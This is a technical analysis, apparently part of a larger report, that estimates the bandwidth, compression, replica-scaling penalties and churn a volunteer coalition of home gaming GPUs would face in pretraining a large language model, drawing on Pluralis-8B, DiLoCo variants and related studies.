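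Delay is easier to tolerate when replicas average parameters instead of gradients. A gradient is only useful for the step that produced it, and the next step's gradient can be very different. Parameters change slowly, so an average that arrives a few steps late is still nearly right. But if a replica replaced its parameters with the late average, it would lose the progress it had made on them since the exchange began.

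Ajanthan and colleagues at Pluralis Research correct for this by having each replica track how far its parameters typically move during the delay, then add that movement to the old average when it arrives. They trained models of up to 1 billion parameters this way and matched a version in which all machines waited for each other. Their proof that the replicas converge requires lower learning rates when fewer parameters are averaged, but they used normal rates in the experiments.

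Pluralis used a simpler correction for Pluralis-8B, an 8.6-billion-parameter model that volunteers and the company trained over the internet in 2026. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, describe the system behind that run. Each replica saves a snapshot of the selected parameters when an exchange begins. When the average arrives, it makes this update:

new value = current value + (average − snapshot)

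This moves the replica toward the others and keeps the updates it made in the meantime. The run averaged 5% of the parameters every 20 steps, so each parameter was averaged once every 400 steps. A card holding 5.8 billion parameters would send 9.3 Gbit per exchange in 32-bit numbers, which takes about two and a half minutes at 60 Mbit/s (our calculation). Twenty steps of half a million tokens would take the example replica more than half an hour, so the exchange could finish while training continued.

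### Passing activations from home to home

Traffic along the chain is harder to reduce. A card can't start on a piece of text until the previous stage's activations arrive, so they can't be sent less often.

Larger models have an advantage here. Each token crosses a stage boundary as a list of numbers whose length is the model's width. Doubling the width doubles the traffic per token but quadruples the parameters in each layer, because they are arranged in matrices that grow in both directions. The computing per transmitted byte therefore doubles. Max Ryabinin and colleagues called this the square-cube law in their 2023 work on SWARM, a system for pipeline training on unreliable machines.

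SWARM also doesn't tie a replica to a fixed chain of machines. *SENTINEL* (2026), a paper on checking the work of untrusted participants, explains that separate trainer programs send each microbatch (a small portion of a batch) through the stages, choosing a machine for each stage partly at random. This makes it easier to work around slow or missing machines, but it doesn't reduce the traffic.

Despite the square-cube law, an RTX 4090 training the example model over a home connection would spend more than 95% of its time waiting for data. If the model's width is 16,384, each layer has about 3.2 billion parameters and the model has about 90 layers, close to the 100 assumed earlier. Each sequence of 4,096 tokens then sends 67 million numbers across each boundary, or 1.07 Gbit in 16-bit form, which takes 18 seconds at 60 Mbit/s. The card needs only about 0.15 seconds for one layer's forward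 pass on the same sequence and 0.3 seconds for the backward pass (our calculation).

Ordinary compression doesn't solve this. Compression errors partly average out when replicas send gradients, but in a pipeline each stage computes with the previous stage's output, so an error at one boundary affects every later layer and comes back through the gradients. *Subspace Networks* (Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2025) tested top-k sparsification and a standard low-rank method at 100-fold compression on an eight-layer model, and neither converged. Quantization also failed, and it can shrink 16-bit numbers at most 16-fold.

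Their own method changes the model so that its activations are easy to compress. In a transformer, the usual design for language models, each token starts with a list of numbers, its embedding, and each layer adds its output to those numbers. Two matrices in each layer produce these outputs. Ramasinghe and colleagues restrict the matrices so that every output is a combination of the same few fixed directions, which together span a small subspace. The sum of the outputs therefore lies in that subspace too, however many layers there are.

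The sending machine subtracts a fixed part of the embedding and sends the remainder as coordinates along the shared directions. In the experiments, this took 40 numbers per token instead of 4,096. The receiving machine rebuilds the full list from the coordinates, then uses the token's identity to look up the fixed part and adds it back. The machines compress gradients the same way on the return trip.

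This transmission is lossless because nothing outside the subspace needs sending. However, restricting the matrices limits what the model can learn, so the model may still be worse than an unrestricted one.

The speed gain is well supported. On an eight-layer model with about 2 billion parameters, eight GPUs linked at 80 Mbit/s processed 592 tokens a second with compression and 36 without. The same GPUs processed 603 with 100 Gbit/s links and no compression. Ramasinghe and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter model in 32 stages on 64 cloud GPUs across North America, Europe and Asia, with links of 60 to 350 Mbit/s. With compression, training ran as fast as it did uncompressed in a single region, and 13 times as fast as it did uncompressed across the same distances.

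The table compares putting one layer of the example model on each card, which suits a 24 GB card, with putting two, which suits a 32 GB card. Each card sends activations forward and gradients back, so it uploads 2.15 Gbit per sequence before compression. The figures assume every card runs at 1.8 × 10^14 FLOP/s, and a faster card would need a proportionally faster connection to stay busy (our calculation).

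| | One layer per card | Two layers per card |
|---|---|---|
| Computing time per sequence | 0.44 s | 0.88 s |
| Upload time at 60 Mbit/s, uncompressed | 36 s | 36 s |
| Upload time at 60 Mbit/s, 8-fold compression | 4.5 s | 4.5 s |
| Upload time at 60 Mbit/s, 100-fold compression | 0.36 s | 0.36 s |
| Upload speed needed at 8-fold compression | 610 Mbit/s | 305 Mbit/s |
| Upload speed needed at 100-fold compression | 49 Mbit/s | 24 Mbit/s |

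With 100-fold compression, a typical home connection is just fast enough for a card that holds one layer and has capacity to spare for a card that holds two. With 8-fold compression, a card that holds two layers would compute only about a fifth of the time. So whether ordinary homes can take part depends largely on whether a model can still train well with close to 100-fold compression.

### What compression does to the model

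Researchers disagree about how much quality subspace networks lose. Ramasinghe and colleagues found no loss. They trained a 640-million-parameter model on 12 billion tokens with and without compression, for the same number of steps, and the compressed model did slightly better, with a perplexity of 12.53 against 12.61. (Perplexity is another way to express the loss, and lower is better.)

Janson, Oyallon and Belilovsky (2026) got a very different result in *Learned Subspace Compression for Communication-Efficient Pipeline Parallelism*. They trained models of 150 million to 1 billion parameters on equal numbers of tokens. At only 4- to 8-fold compression, subspace networks had 8% to 26% higher loss than training without compression, and the gap was widest for the largest model.

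A third set of experiments falls in between. *Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs* (Obeidi, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) combined SparseLoCo between replicas with subspace compression within them, the combination a coalition of gamers would need. It trained a 512-million-parameter model on 10 billion tokens with eight replicas, four pipeline stages and 50 inner steps. In its Heterogeneous SparseLoCo version, only some replicas compress their activations, and the others run on well-connected clusters that don't need to. The table gives the increase in loss over SparseLoCo without activation compression.

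| Compression of activations | All replicas compressed | Half of replicas compressed |
|---|---|---|
| 8-fold | 3.8% | 3.3% |
| 24-fold | 5.8% | 5.4% |
| 96-fold | 8.1% | 7.4% |
| 768-fold | 12.4% | 9.8% |

Even small percentages like these matter because loss falls slowly as compute grows. Without activation compression, the 512-million-parameter model reached a loss of 2.73, and a 178-million-parameter model trained with about a tenth of the compute reached 3.07. With 96-fold compression, the larger model reached 2.96. By our interpolation between the two uncompressed runs, training without compression would reach that loss with about a quarter of the larger model's compute. This estimate is rough because it relies on two small runs, but at full scale, losing the equivalent of about three-quarters of the compute would far outweigh the benefit of reduced communication.

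Training for longer recovers part of the difference. With 8-fold compression and 20% more tokens, the loss fell to 2.78, or 2.75 when half of the replicas were uncompressed. According to Obeidi and colleagues, mixing helped because compression pushes every compressed replica's updates off course in a similar way, and uncompressed replicas dilute this shared error. Mixing didn't help when the replicas synchronized at every step. A coalition of only gaming cards wouldn't have any uncompressed replicas, so the middle column of the table is the relevant one.

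The speed results are estimates from simulation. For a 70-billion-parameter model split into four stages, links of 100 Mbit/s to 1 Gbit/s between stages would allow compute utilization above 97% with compression.

Some of the disagreement probably comes from differences in implementation. With ordinary AdamW and 8-fold compression, Obeidi and colleagues measured a penalty of only 2.2% at 512 million parameters. Janson and colleagues reported 14% to 16% for the AdamW version at 500 million parameters, even with weaker, 6-fold compression. Obeidi and colleagues changed the method, for example by leaving out a step they found harmful, which repeatedly forces some of the matrices back into the subspace. The groups also have a stake in the outcome. Pluralis developed subspace networks, and Janson and Belilovsky, who worked on both of the critical studies, propose a competing method.

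That method learns a separate set of directions for each stage boundary during training, instead of imposing one set on the whole model. In a test with 128 directions, the learned set captured about 80% of the variation in the activations, compared with about 36% for a fixed random set. At 4- to 8-fold compression, the loss stayed within about 2% of ordinary training. Adding a form of quantization increased compression to 16-fold at 1 billion parameters with a loss 2% to 3% higher, but the model's benchmark scores fell to about the level of random guessing. Janson and colleagues haven't shown that learned directions work near 100-fold compression.

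The Pluralis-8B run trained successfully with 100-fold compression, but Avraham and colleagues compared it with a data-center run that had the same compression built in, so the comparison doesn't measure any loss of quality from compression itself. They do offer one reason for optimism about larger models, which is that the number of directions needed grew more slowly than the model's width. Their 1-billion-parameter model used 40 directions at a width of 2,048, and Pluralis-8B needed only about 51 at a width of 5,120. If that pattern continues, a model with a width of 16,384 could tolerate strong compression better than the small models in these experiments. They don't claim a general law from two models, and nobody has measured the loss of quality at a scale close to 290 billion parameters.

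### How fast a home connection has to be

Avraham and colleagues estimated the bandwidth a participant in Pluralis-8B would need in the worst case. They assumed that a card handles three forward and three backward messages a second and has to exchange 5% of its parameters within ten seconds:

bandwidth = activation and gradient traffic + (size of the parameter exchange ÷ time allowed)

The result was about 113 Mbit/s in each direction with 16-bit numbers in the parameter exchange, and 186 Mbit/s with 32-bit numbers. That is two to three times the typical home upload speed. Many households with fast downloads would also upload too slowly, since a pipeline stage sends about as much data as it receives.

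Most of this requirement comes from the parameter exchange. The compressed activations and gradients need only about 40 Mbit/s (our calculation). The ten-second limit is stricter than necessary, because the exchange runs in the background, and the real run allowed up to 150 seconds for it. Over 150 seconds, the 32-bit exchange would need about 10 Mbit/s, bringing the total to 50 Mbit/s (our calculation). A typical home connection could carry that, but only if it were perfectly steady and nobody else in the house were using it.

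Tests on simulated connections suggest that a margin is necessary. Fewer than 15% of exchanges failed to finish at 200 Mbit/s, but a larger share failed at 50 and 100 Mbit/s. Most of the data in the failed exchanges still got through, so training could continue. For the public run, Avraham and colleagues required a download speed of at least 200 Mbit/s and a delay of at most 80 milliseconds. Only Pluralis's own well-connected machines calculated the averages, while contributors sent their parameters and received the results. A coalition without such machines would have to divide that work among homes, which would then have to upload more data.

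The example model would benefit less from the square-cube law than its size suggests, because gaming cards have too little memory to hold many of its layers. Computing per transmitted byte grows with both the model's width and the number of layers on each machine. The example is 3.2 times as wide as Pluralis-8B, but a gaming card can hold only one or two of its layers, compared with the four on each contributor's card in the Pluralis-8B run. At the same compression and card speed, the example would do 1.6 times as much computing per byte as Pluralis-8B with two layers per card, but only 0.8 times as much with one (our calculation).

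### Longer chains

Pluralis-8B had seven stages, while the example model would need between 50 and 190, depending on the cards' memory and the use of offloading. Adding stages doesn't increase the bandwidth each home needs, as long as each card does the same amount of computing, but it does increase the time a microbatch takes to pass through the chain.

With two layers per card, a sequence would need about 44 seconds of computing to go forward and back through 50 stages. Sending its compressed activations and gradients at 60 Mbit/s would add about 18 seconds. If each visit to a stage also added an 80-millisecond round trip, the total would be about 70 seconds. Each card would work on that sequence for less than one second, so the chain would need about 80 sequences in progress at once to keep every card busy. A seven-stage chain of the same cards would need about 11 sequences (our calculation).

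Keeping all the cards in a long chain busy is difficult if every stage has to finish a batch before updating its parameters. With S stages and M microbatches in a batch, cards sit idle for (S − 1) ÷ (M + S − 1) of the time, even if the network causes no delay. A batch of half a million tokens contains 128 sequences. With one sequence per microbatch, cards would be idle about 4% of the time with 7 stages, 28% with 50, 44% with 100 and 60% with 190 (our calculation). Larger batches would reduce the idle time, but above a certain size they improve the model less per token.

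The alternative is to let each stage update its parameters without waiting for the others. This removes the idle time, but a stage may then change its parameters several times between a microbatch's forward and backward passes, so the gradients that come back are out of date. The delay varies by stage and grows with the length of the chain. Ajanthan and colleagues compensate by using each stage's most recent parameter change to predict where its parameters will be, which worked in their experiments on models with up to 1 billion parameters. It is not known whether this would work with the delays of a fifty-stage chain.

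Agora's design adds more delay because each stage sends its results to a trainer program, which keeps a copy for the backward pass and forwards them to the next stage. The number of round trips therefore rises in proportion to the number of stages. More trainers can keep more microbatches moving, but each one also joins the shared directory that machines use to find each other, and Avraham and colleagues report that this directory slows down disproportionately as it grows. In their public run, contributors with longer delays processed fewer microbatches, partly because they also tended to have slower cards. Bandwidth above the minimum made no difference.

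They expect delay to matter less in larger models, since a fixed round trip takes up a smaller share of the time when each stage has more to compute. This holds if stages grow with the model, but a project limited to gaming cards would mostly have to add stages instead. Such a project could reduce the delay by building each chain from homes near each other, as Obeidi and colleagues suggest for groups of small participants.

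The 32-stage experiment by Ramasinghe and colleagues is the closest test of a long chain over slow links and shows that compressed data can pass through that many stages without slowing training. But it used identical cloud GPUs that stayed online. In a volunteer project, every stage needs enough working cards at all times, because the stage with the least capacity sets the speed of the whole chain. With fifty stages, the organizers would have to keep fifty separate groups of cards supplied and synchronized. Pluralis had seven stages and ran the first and last entirely on its own machines.

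## The extra compute needed when many copies train separately

A chain of 50 or 100 homes makes only one replica, and a run of 10^25 FLOP would need hundreds of them. About 29,000 RTX 4090s could do the computation in 100 days if each ran at 30% MFU in 16-bit arithmetic and was online 80% of the time. They would form about 290 replicas of 100 cards, or 580 replicas of 50 (our calculation). Each replica would train alone for perhaps 50 steps between exchanges, which wastes more compute as the number of replicas grows.

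### Why separate training wastes work

Part of each replica's gradient would improve the model on any text, and the rest is noise specific to the text in its batch. In ordinary data parallelism, the replicas average their gradients at every step, which removes much of this noise before they compute the next gradient. In DiLoCo, each replica updates its weights using only its own noisy gradients for the whole round, so it computes most of them on a model that has already drifted from the others.

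Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) found in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* that the changes different replicas make in a round are almost at right angles to each other. If M changes of equal length are at right angles, their average is 1/√M as long as each one. With 290 replicas, that is about a seventeenth (our calculation), so most of the movement the cards computed cancels out.

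*High dimensional theory of two-phase optimizers* (Agarwala, 2026) works out the effect exactly for linear regression, a much simpler problem than language modeling. When R replicas share a fixed total batch, the noise in the averaged result is a sum of terms, and a term that combines the noise of s different inner steps is proportional to R^(s − 1). Noise from single steps (s = 1) therefore averages out as well as it would in one cluster, but noise that builds on earlier noise grows with R. Dividing the inner learning rate (the size of each inner update) by √R and enlarging the outer step to compensate cancel most of this growth, but the correction stops working when R is large.

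The optimizer also causes a problem, which *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling* (Belilovsky, Horoi and colleagues, 2026) traces to the first inner step. Suppose three replicas compute gradients of +3, −1 and −1 for the same parameter. The average is positive. But if an optimizer keeps only the sign of each gradient, the replicas contribute +1, −1 and −1, and the average is negative, so the parameter moves the wrong way. Adam is less extreme, but it also rescales each replica's gradient before the replicas average their updates.

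### Measurements with up to eight replicas

The most thorough measurements come from Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*. They trained models of 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters at Google, using 20 tokens per parameter and 30 inner steps per round. For each size they compared data parallelism with DiLoCo on one, two, four and eight replicas, and searched for the best learning rates and batch size each time. They then trained models of 4 and 10 billion parameters with settings predicted from the smaller ones.

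The table shows how much higher the loss was with DiLoCo than with data parallelism for the same compute. For the last column, we used the paper's fitted curve for data parallelism to convert the eight-replica loss into compute.

| Model size | 2 replicas | 4 replicas | 8 replicas | Compute needed with 8 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% | 2.2 times |
| 180 million | +0.3% | +1.1% | +2.3% | 1.6 times |
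| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% | 1.4 times |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% | 1.25 times |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested | |

The penalty shrinks as models grow. If that continued, it might disappear long before 290 billion parameters, but the largest runs give some reason to doubt this. The fitted curves for four replicas and for data parallelism cross at about 4 billion parameters, so four replicas should do better above that size. At 10 billion, however, they were still 0.29% worse, slightly more than the 0.26% at 2.4 billion (our calculations). This is weak evidence, because the predicted settings may have been less than ideal.

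Longer rounds need more compute. In *OpenDiLoCo*, Jaghouar, Ong and Hagemann (2024) of Prime Intellect trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model with four replicas. It reached a perplexity of 10.76 with 125 inner steps per round and 11.14 with 500. Data parallelism reached 10.52 with the same compute and 11.85 with a quarter of it. Interpolating between those two results, we estimate that the 125-step run used about 1.3 times as much compute as data parallelism would have needed to reach the same perplexity, and the 500-step run about 1.9 times.

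They also trained a 150-million-parameter model with eight replicas. It nearly matched data parallelism after 88,000 steps (13.73 against 13.68) but did much worse in shorter runs. They attribute this to extra replicas not speeding up early training the way a larger batch does.

### From eight replicas to hundreds

Epoch AI interprets the results of Charles and colleagues to mean that training with eight replicas takes 1.5 times as much compute as training with one. If compute rises by the same percentage each time the number of replicas doubles, it rises by about 14% per doubling, or as the number of replicas to the power 0.195. On that basis, Epoch AI estimates that training across 10,000 nodes would take 6 times as much compute.

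That estimate treats each node as a replica, but here each replica takes many cards. The example model needs 190 cards per replica without offloading, so 29,000 cards make about 150 replicas, and the same rule gives a factor of 2.7. With more practical replicas of 100 or 50 cards, the factor is 3.0 or 3.5 (our calculation). Long chains therefore have the advantage of leaving fewer replicas to reconcile.

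All of these figures go far beyond the data. The most replicas tested in that study was eight. The 10,000-node estimate assumes 1,250 times as many, and even 150 replicas is 19 times as many. The model is also 120 times larger than the largest one trained with eight replicas.

*Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (Horoi, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) tested many more replicas on small models, with up to 128 replicas of a 178-million-parameter model and up to 64 of a 512-million-parameter model, again with 30 inner steps. It also introduced IsoLoCo, a method for combining the replicas' updates. IsoLoCo splits each averaged matrix of changes into independent directions and gives them all the same strength, so that a few strong directions no longer dominate.

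The table shows how much compute the 512-million-parameter model needed compared with training with data parallelism. We interpolated between the data-parallel runs at the two model sizes, so the figures are rough.

| Replicas | Epoch AI's rule | DiLoCo, measured | IsoLoCo, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| 16 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| 32 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| 64 | 2.3 | 7.1 | 2.1 |

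The rule fits plain DiLoCo at 8 and 16 replicas but is much too optimistic at 64. With 64 replicas, the 512-million-parameter model reached a loss of 2.863. Data parallelism reached an only slightly worse loss of 2.881 with a 178-million-parameter model and about an eighth of the compute.

This test is harsher than a real project would be in one respect, because each replica trained on a smaller batch. Horoi and colleagues kept the total batch at 2 million tokens, so each of 64 replicas trained on only about 31,000 tokens per step, while a replica made of gaming cards would use about half a million. Small batches are a particular problem for Adam because they make its running average of squared gradients unreliable. Belilovsky and colleagues found that lengthening this average as the batch shrinks partly reduces the harm.

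### Methods that reduce the penalty

IsoLoCo reduces the compute needed at 64 replicas from 7.1 to 2.1 times that of ordinary data parallelism. Part of that gain is unrelated to the number of replicas, because IsoLoCo did better than ordinary data parallelism even with a single replica, and a data center could use it too. Compared with its own single-replica result, IsoLoCo needed about 3.1 times the compute at 64 replicas (our calculation).

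IsoLoCo's penalty also shrinks as models get larger. At 64 replicas, its loss was 6.3% higher than data parallelism's for the smaller model and 3.2% higher for the larger one (our calculation), although the larger model also had a larger batch. Horoi and colleagues haven't tested IsoLoCo with strongly compressed updates or with pipelines that run over slow connections, and training on gaming cards would require both.

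MuLoCo instead changes the inner optimizer from AdamW to Muon, which evens out the strengths of the different directions in every inner update. With eight replicas, MuLoCo and IsoLoCo performed about equally well. At 128 replicas, combining them worked best. For a model of 178 million parameters, the combination's loss was 0.9% lower than that of IsoLoCo alone, but still almost 9% higher than that of data parallelism (our calculation). Muon should also suit gaming cards because it saves memory by not storing Adam's average of squared gradients.

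Belilovsky and colleagues tested several other optimizers with 8 to 96 replicas. At 96 replicas, the best two, SOAP and SPlus, reduced the degradation relative to data parallelism by up to 6% compared with existing methods. Both store additional matrices that describe past gradients, which would take up memory that is scarce on gaming cards.

The evidence on larger models is encouraging but covers few replicas. Douillard, Rush and colleagues matched the benchmark scores of data parallelism with eight replicas on dense models of up to 9 billion parameters. They average the lengths and directions of the replicas' changes separately, which keeps the combined update from shrinking as replicas are added. On a 2-billion-parameter model with 16 replicas, this method raised the average score on text benchmarks from 52.7 to 54.5. It also raised the score on image benchmarks from 28.2 to 33.6, but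 the score with eight replicas was 37.6.

Training on more tokens also helped. After 26 billion tokens, the 2-billion-parameter model with eight replicas scored 54.4 on text, slightly below the 55.1 reached with data parallelism. After 1.3 trillion tokens, it scored 64.9, slightly above data parallelism's 64.5. A coalition could therefore lose less performance by training a smaller model on more text, which would also save memory.

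Douillard, Rush and colleagues tried the merging method behind IsoLoCo and got better results from plain averaging. They suggest such methods suit models that have trained apart for a long time, whereas their own system merges part of the model at almost every step.

### The limit on batch size

Hundreds of replicas also process a lot of text at once, because every busy card needs at least one sequence to work on. With sequences of 4,096 tokens, 29,000 cards hold about 120 million tokens. Network delays raise this total, because a chain of fifty cards needs about 80 sequences in progress, rather than 50, to stay busy. If each replica used batches of half a million tokens, the total batch would be about 150 million tokens for 290 replicas and 300 million for 580 (our calculation).

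Falcon-180B trained on batches of about 4 million tokens and DeepSeek-V3 on 63 million. A larger batch gives a more accurate gradient, but once the gradient is accurate enough, enlarging the batch further improves it very little. Larger batches also mean fewer updates, because the total amount of text is fixed. *Convergence Bound and Critical Batch Size of Muon Optimizer* (2025) defines the critical batch size as the one that minimizes the total number of gradients computed. Above that size, a run takes somewhat fewer updates but uses more compute overall.

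By two rules of thumb, the best batch size for the example model is well below 120 million tokens. Epoch AI assumes that batch size grows with the 0.3 power of the amount of training text. Scaling down from DeepSeek-V3's batch gives about 48 million tokens. Charles and colleagues found that DiLoCo's best total batch size grows with both model size and the number of replicas. Their formula, which appears to measure batches in sequences of 2,048 tokens, gives 24 million tokens for 290 replicas and 30 million for 580 (our calculations). Both estimates are long extrapolations, but they suggest that a coalition's batches would be several times too large.

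It is hard to say how much compute this would waste. Charles and colleagues found that data parallelism gets worse quickly as batches grow, while DiLoCo is much less sensitive to batch size. The Muon optimizer may also help. *Muon* (2025) reports that the optimizer's advantage in data efficiency persists or grows as batches increase from 128,000 to 8 million tokens, but 8 million is still far below 120 million.

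We calculate that with total batches of 150 to 300 million tokens, each replica would take only 19,000 to 38,000 inner steps in the whole run. In experiments by Jaghouar and colleagues, eight replicas were still clearly behind after 44,000 steps, though those experiments used a much smaller model and smaller batches.

The organizers could reduce the batch by using shorter sequences, or by letting pipeline stages update before a full batch has passed through, though some gradients would then be outdated. They could also use fewer cards for longer. Halving the number of cards halves the tokens in progress and, by Epoch AI's rule, reduces the compute needed by about 13%. A run of 10^26 FLOP in the same 100 days would use 290,000 cards, which would hold 1.2 billion tokens at once. With batches that large, the run would make only about 15,000 updates (our calculation).

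### A range for statistical efficiency

A statistical efficiency of 20% to 50% seems reasonable for 290 to 580 replicas, which means two to five times the compute. Our central estimate is one third, or three times the compute, close to the factor of 3.0 to 3.5 from Epoch AI's rule. The 50% figure assumes that the penalty keeps shrinking as models grow. Extrapolating on that assumption from the 1.25-fold penalty measured at 2.4 billion parameters gives a factor of 1.8 to 2.0 (our calculation). The 20% figure allows for oversized batches and for a penalty that rises faster than Epoch AI's rule predicts, as it did for plain DiLoCo on small models.

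Matching a model trained with 10^25 FLOP in a data center would then take 2 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP on gaming cards, before any loss from compressing activations. If compression wasted half of the compute, the range would double to between 4 × 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP.

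## Machines that drop out, lag behind or send bad results

A chain of 100 homes stops working when any one of its cards goes offline. How much this matters depends on how often cards leave and how quickly others can replace them.

### How often machines leave

Data centers lose machines too. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 405B on 16,384 H100s. Meta attributed about 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. A single failed GPU could force the whole job to restart, because all the GPUs worked in lockstep. Even so, the run spent more than 90% of its time on useful training and needed significant manual intervention only three times.

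Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) report in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* that something fails every 18 minutes at Meta's newer scale of 100,000 GPUs.

Volunteers leave far more often. Avraham and colleagues counted 607 departures in about five weeks from Pluralis-8B, which had about 60 places for contributors. The table compares the rates and applies the Pluralis rate to larger groups. We calculated all the rates except the 18-minute figure.

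| Group | Size | Departures or failures per machine | For the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B | 16,384 GPUs | One in 5.8 years | One every 3 hours |
| Meta's newer scale | 100,000 GPUs | One in 3.4 years | One every 18 minutes |
| Pluralis-8B contributors | 60 places | One in 3.5 days | One every 80 minutes |
| One chain at the Pluralis rate | 100 cards | One in 3.5 days | One every 50 minutes |
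| A coalition at the Pluralis rate | 29,000 cards | One in 3.5 days | One every 10 seconds |

The Pluralis count includes repeat departures by the same machine. Ordinary gamers might leave more often than those contributors, since about a fifth of the contributed machines had data-center cards. If every owner took their card back once a day to play games, the coalition would lose a card every three seconds, and a 100-card chain would lose one every 14 minutes (our calculation).

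### Keeping one failure from stopping the run

Training in lockstep is impractical at these rates. Salpekar and colleagues found that restarting 100,000 GPUs took up to 10 minutes. With a failure every 18 minutes, that left 44% of the time for training. They raised that share to 80% by restarting only the failed replica while the others kept training.

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* lets the replicas run more independently. Each trains at its own pace and sends updates to a central program. Once a minimum number of replicas have sent updates, the program waits briefly for more if there is time to spare, then combines what it has and leaves out the rest. It gives more weight to updates from replicas that have processed more text.

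The Google team simulated this system with 2.4 million chips that each failed once a year. That is one failure every 13 seconds, close to the coalition's rate (our calculation). When all the chips ran in lockstep, they did useful work 18% of the time, or 40% if the cluster could shrink around failed chips. With 16 separate replicas, they did useful work 86% of the time.

This result doesn't carry over directly to gaming cards. When a chip failed in the simulation, its replica continued with fewer chips. A chain of home cards can't do that, because each card holds layers that no other card in the chain has, and a replacement must download them first. For one layer of the example model, the master copy and Adam's averages total about 35 GB, which takes 23 minutes to download at 200 Mbit/s. Even if a replacement always started downloading at once, a fixed chain of 100 cards would be complete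 only 63% of the time at the Pluralis rate, or 21% with downloads at 60 Mbit/s (our calculation).

### Choosing a new route for each piece of text

Agora, the system behind Pluralis-8B, avoids this problem by routing each text sequence separately, as SWARM does. At every stage, a trainer program picks one card from the pool that holds the stage's layers, as follows:

1. Each card announces itself in a shared directory every 30 seconds. Its entry soon expires if the announcements stop, so crashed cards disappear from the list.
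2. For every card, the trainer keeps a running total of the work it has assigned, measured in estimated computing time. The next sequence goes to the card with the lowest total. A slow card's total rises faster, so it receives fewer sequences.
3. If a card fails to process a sequence, the trainer avoids it for a while.
4. In the backward pass, the trainer returns to the same cards it used in the forward pass. If one has left, another card from its pool does the work.

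The fourth rule exists because cards in the same pool have slightly different parameters between averaging rounds, so a card that didn't do the forward pass computes a slightly wrong gradient. In a test on a 1-billion-parameter model, choosing cards freely for the backward pass raised the loss by about 0.4 after 8,000 steps, a large increase. But departures would rarely cause this problem. At the Pluralis rate, at most about 1% of sequences in a fifty-stage pipeline would lose a card between the two passes (our calculation).

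New machines can also slow a run. In Node0, an earlier Pluralis run, trainers gave newcomers work first to measure their speed. Snewin explains in *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack* that slow machines kept joining and leaving, each taking work that faster machines should have had. Total throughput dropped significantly until the team moved newcomers to the back of the queue.

Pluralis kept extra cards in the stages open to volunteers and assigned each newcomer to a stage that was short of cards, so that no single stage would slow the whole pipeline. Larger pools need proportionally fewer spares. If 29,000 cards formed 100 pools of 290 and each card was independently online 80% of the time, the weakest pool would typically have about 7% fewer cards online than the average pool (our calculation).

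Departures do more damage when many machines leave together. Around step 38,000 of the Pluralis-8B run, one stage lost many of its cards and throughput dipped across the whole pipeline. Near step 40,000, a large group of contributors left at once, and the training loss became visibly unstable. It recovered without intervention within a few thousand steps, which we calculate took roughly two days at about 50 seconds a step.

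### Bringing a newcomer up to date

A contributor joining Pluralis-8B downloaded a saved copy of its stage, which was usually out of date by the time the download finished. Including those old parameters in the next average would have set back the other cards, so any card more than three steps behind went through two phases.

For the first 400 steps, the card processed no text. It joined the averaging rounds with a weight of zero, so it received the averages but added nothing to them. Those 400 steps were just enough for the rounds to refresh every parameter once.

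For the next 100 steps, the card processed real text to rebuild Adam's running averages, but its parameters were still left out of the rounds. By the end, its old average of squared gradients had fallen to 0.6% of its original weight. After that, the card became a full member. Avraham and colleagues saw no significant jumps in loss when cards finished this procedure.

The procedure is slow, however. At 50 seconds a step, 500 steps take about seven hours. That is 8% of a stay of three and a half days, but a gamer's card lent for eight hours overnight would be a full member for only about one hour and would have to start over the next night (our calculation).

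Salpekar and colleagues have a much faster method for data centers. A recovering replica downloads the current parameters while the others work on the next step. At the end of that step, it submits a gradient of zero, receives the others' gradients and makes the same update, so it is then up to date. But the download has to finish within one step. A card holding one layer of the example model would need a 5.6 Gbit/s connection to download 35 GB in 50 seconds (our calculation).

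Long DiLoCo rounds would make this approach feasible at home, since a fifty-card replica takes about 84 minutes to run 50 inner steps. A card holding two layers would need to download about 70 GB, which takes 46 minutes at 200 Mbit/s, so it could apply the next combined update with the other cards and start work in the following round (our calculation). At 60 Mbit/s the download would take more than two and a half hours, so cards with slow connections would need to store their state locally and apply the updates they missed.

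### How much unreliability training tolerates

A card that stays connected but keeps failing can do more harm than one that leaves. Pluralis can't control its contributors' computers, so each computer runs a program that monitors the card's work. The program shuts down the card's training process after a GPU error, invalid numbers in the gradients, a lost connection, or failure in two of the last three averaging rounds. The owner can then rejoin from the beginning.

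When a card fails during an averaging round, the others average whatever has arrived and keep their own values for anything missing. Avraham and colleagues tested this by disconnecting up to five contributors in the middle of a round, which had no noticeable effect on the rest. Disconnecting four of the machines that calculate the averages left the round incomplete, but later rounds were normal.

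Two experiments on 1-billion-parameter models tested how slow connections affect training. In the first, the team slowed some machines' connections until the fastest machines were doing up to ten times as much work as the slowest. The loss stayed close to that of a run with equal machines and no departures. In the second, the team added 36 machines with network delays of 80 milliseconds. Some averaging rounds stretched to 277 seconds, and the loss fell more slowly until seven of the new machines had shut themselves down.

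All the machines in this experiment had the same GPU model, so the experiment tested unequal amounts of work rather than different hardware. An RTX 5090's rated speed is only 3.4 times that of an RTX 5070, well within the range tested. Different cards may also use different number formats. Luo, Cai and colleagues (2026) warn in *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* that mixing formats can cause silent errors when machines combine their gradients.

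In the second experiment, the team deliberately made some cards fail averaging rounds. When fewer than about 85% of the expected cards took part, the loss almost stopped falling. It fell at its earlier pace again once the faulty cards were gone. The threshold is rough, since it comes from one run with 16 machines per stage.

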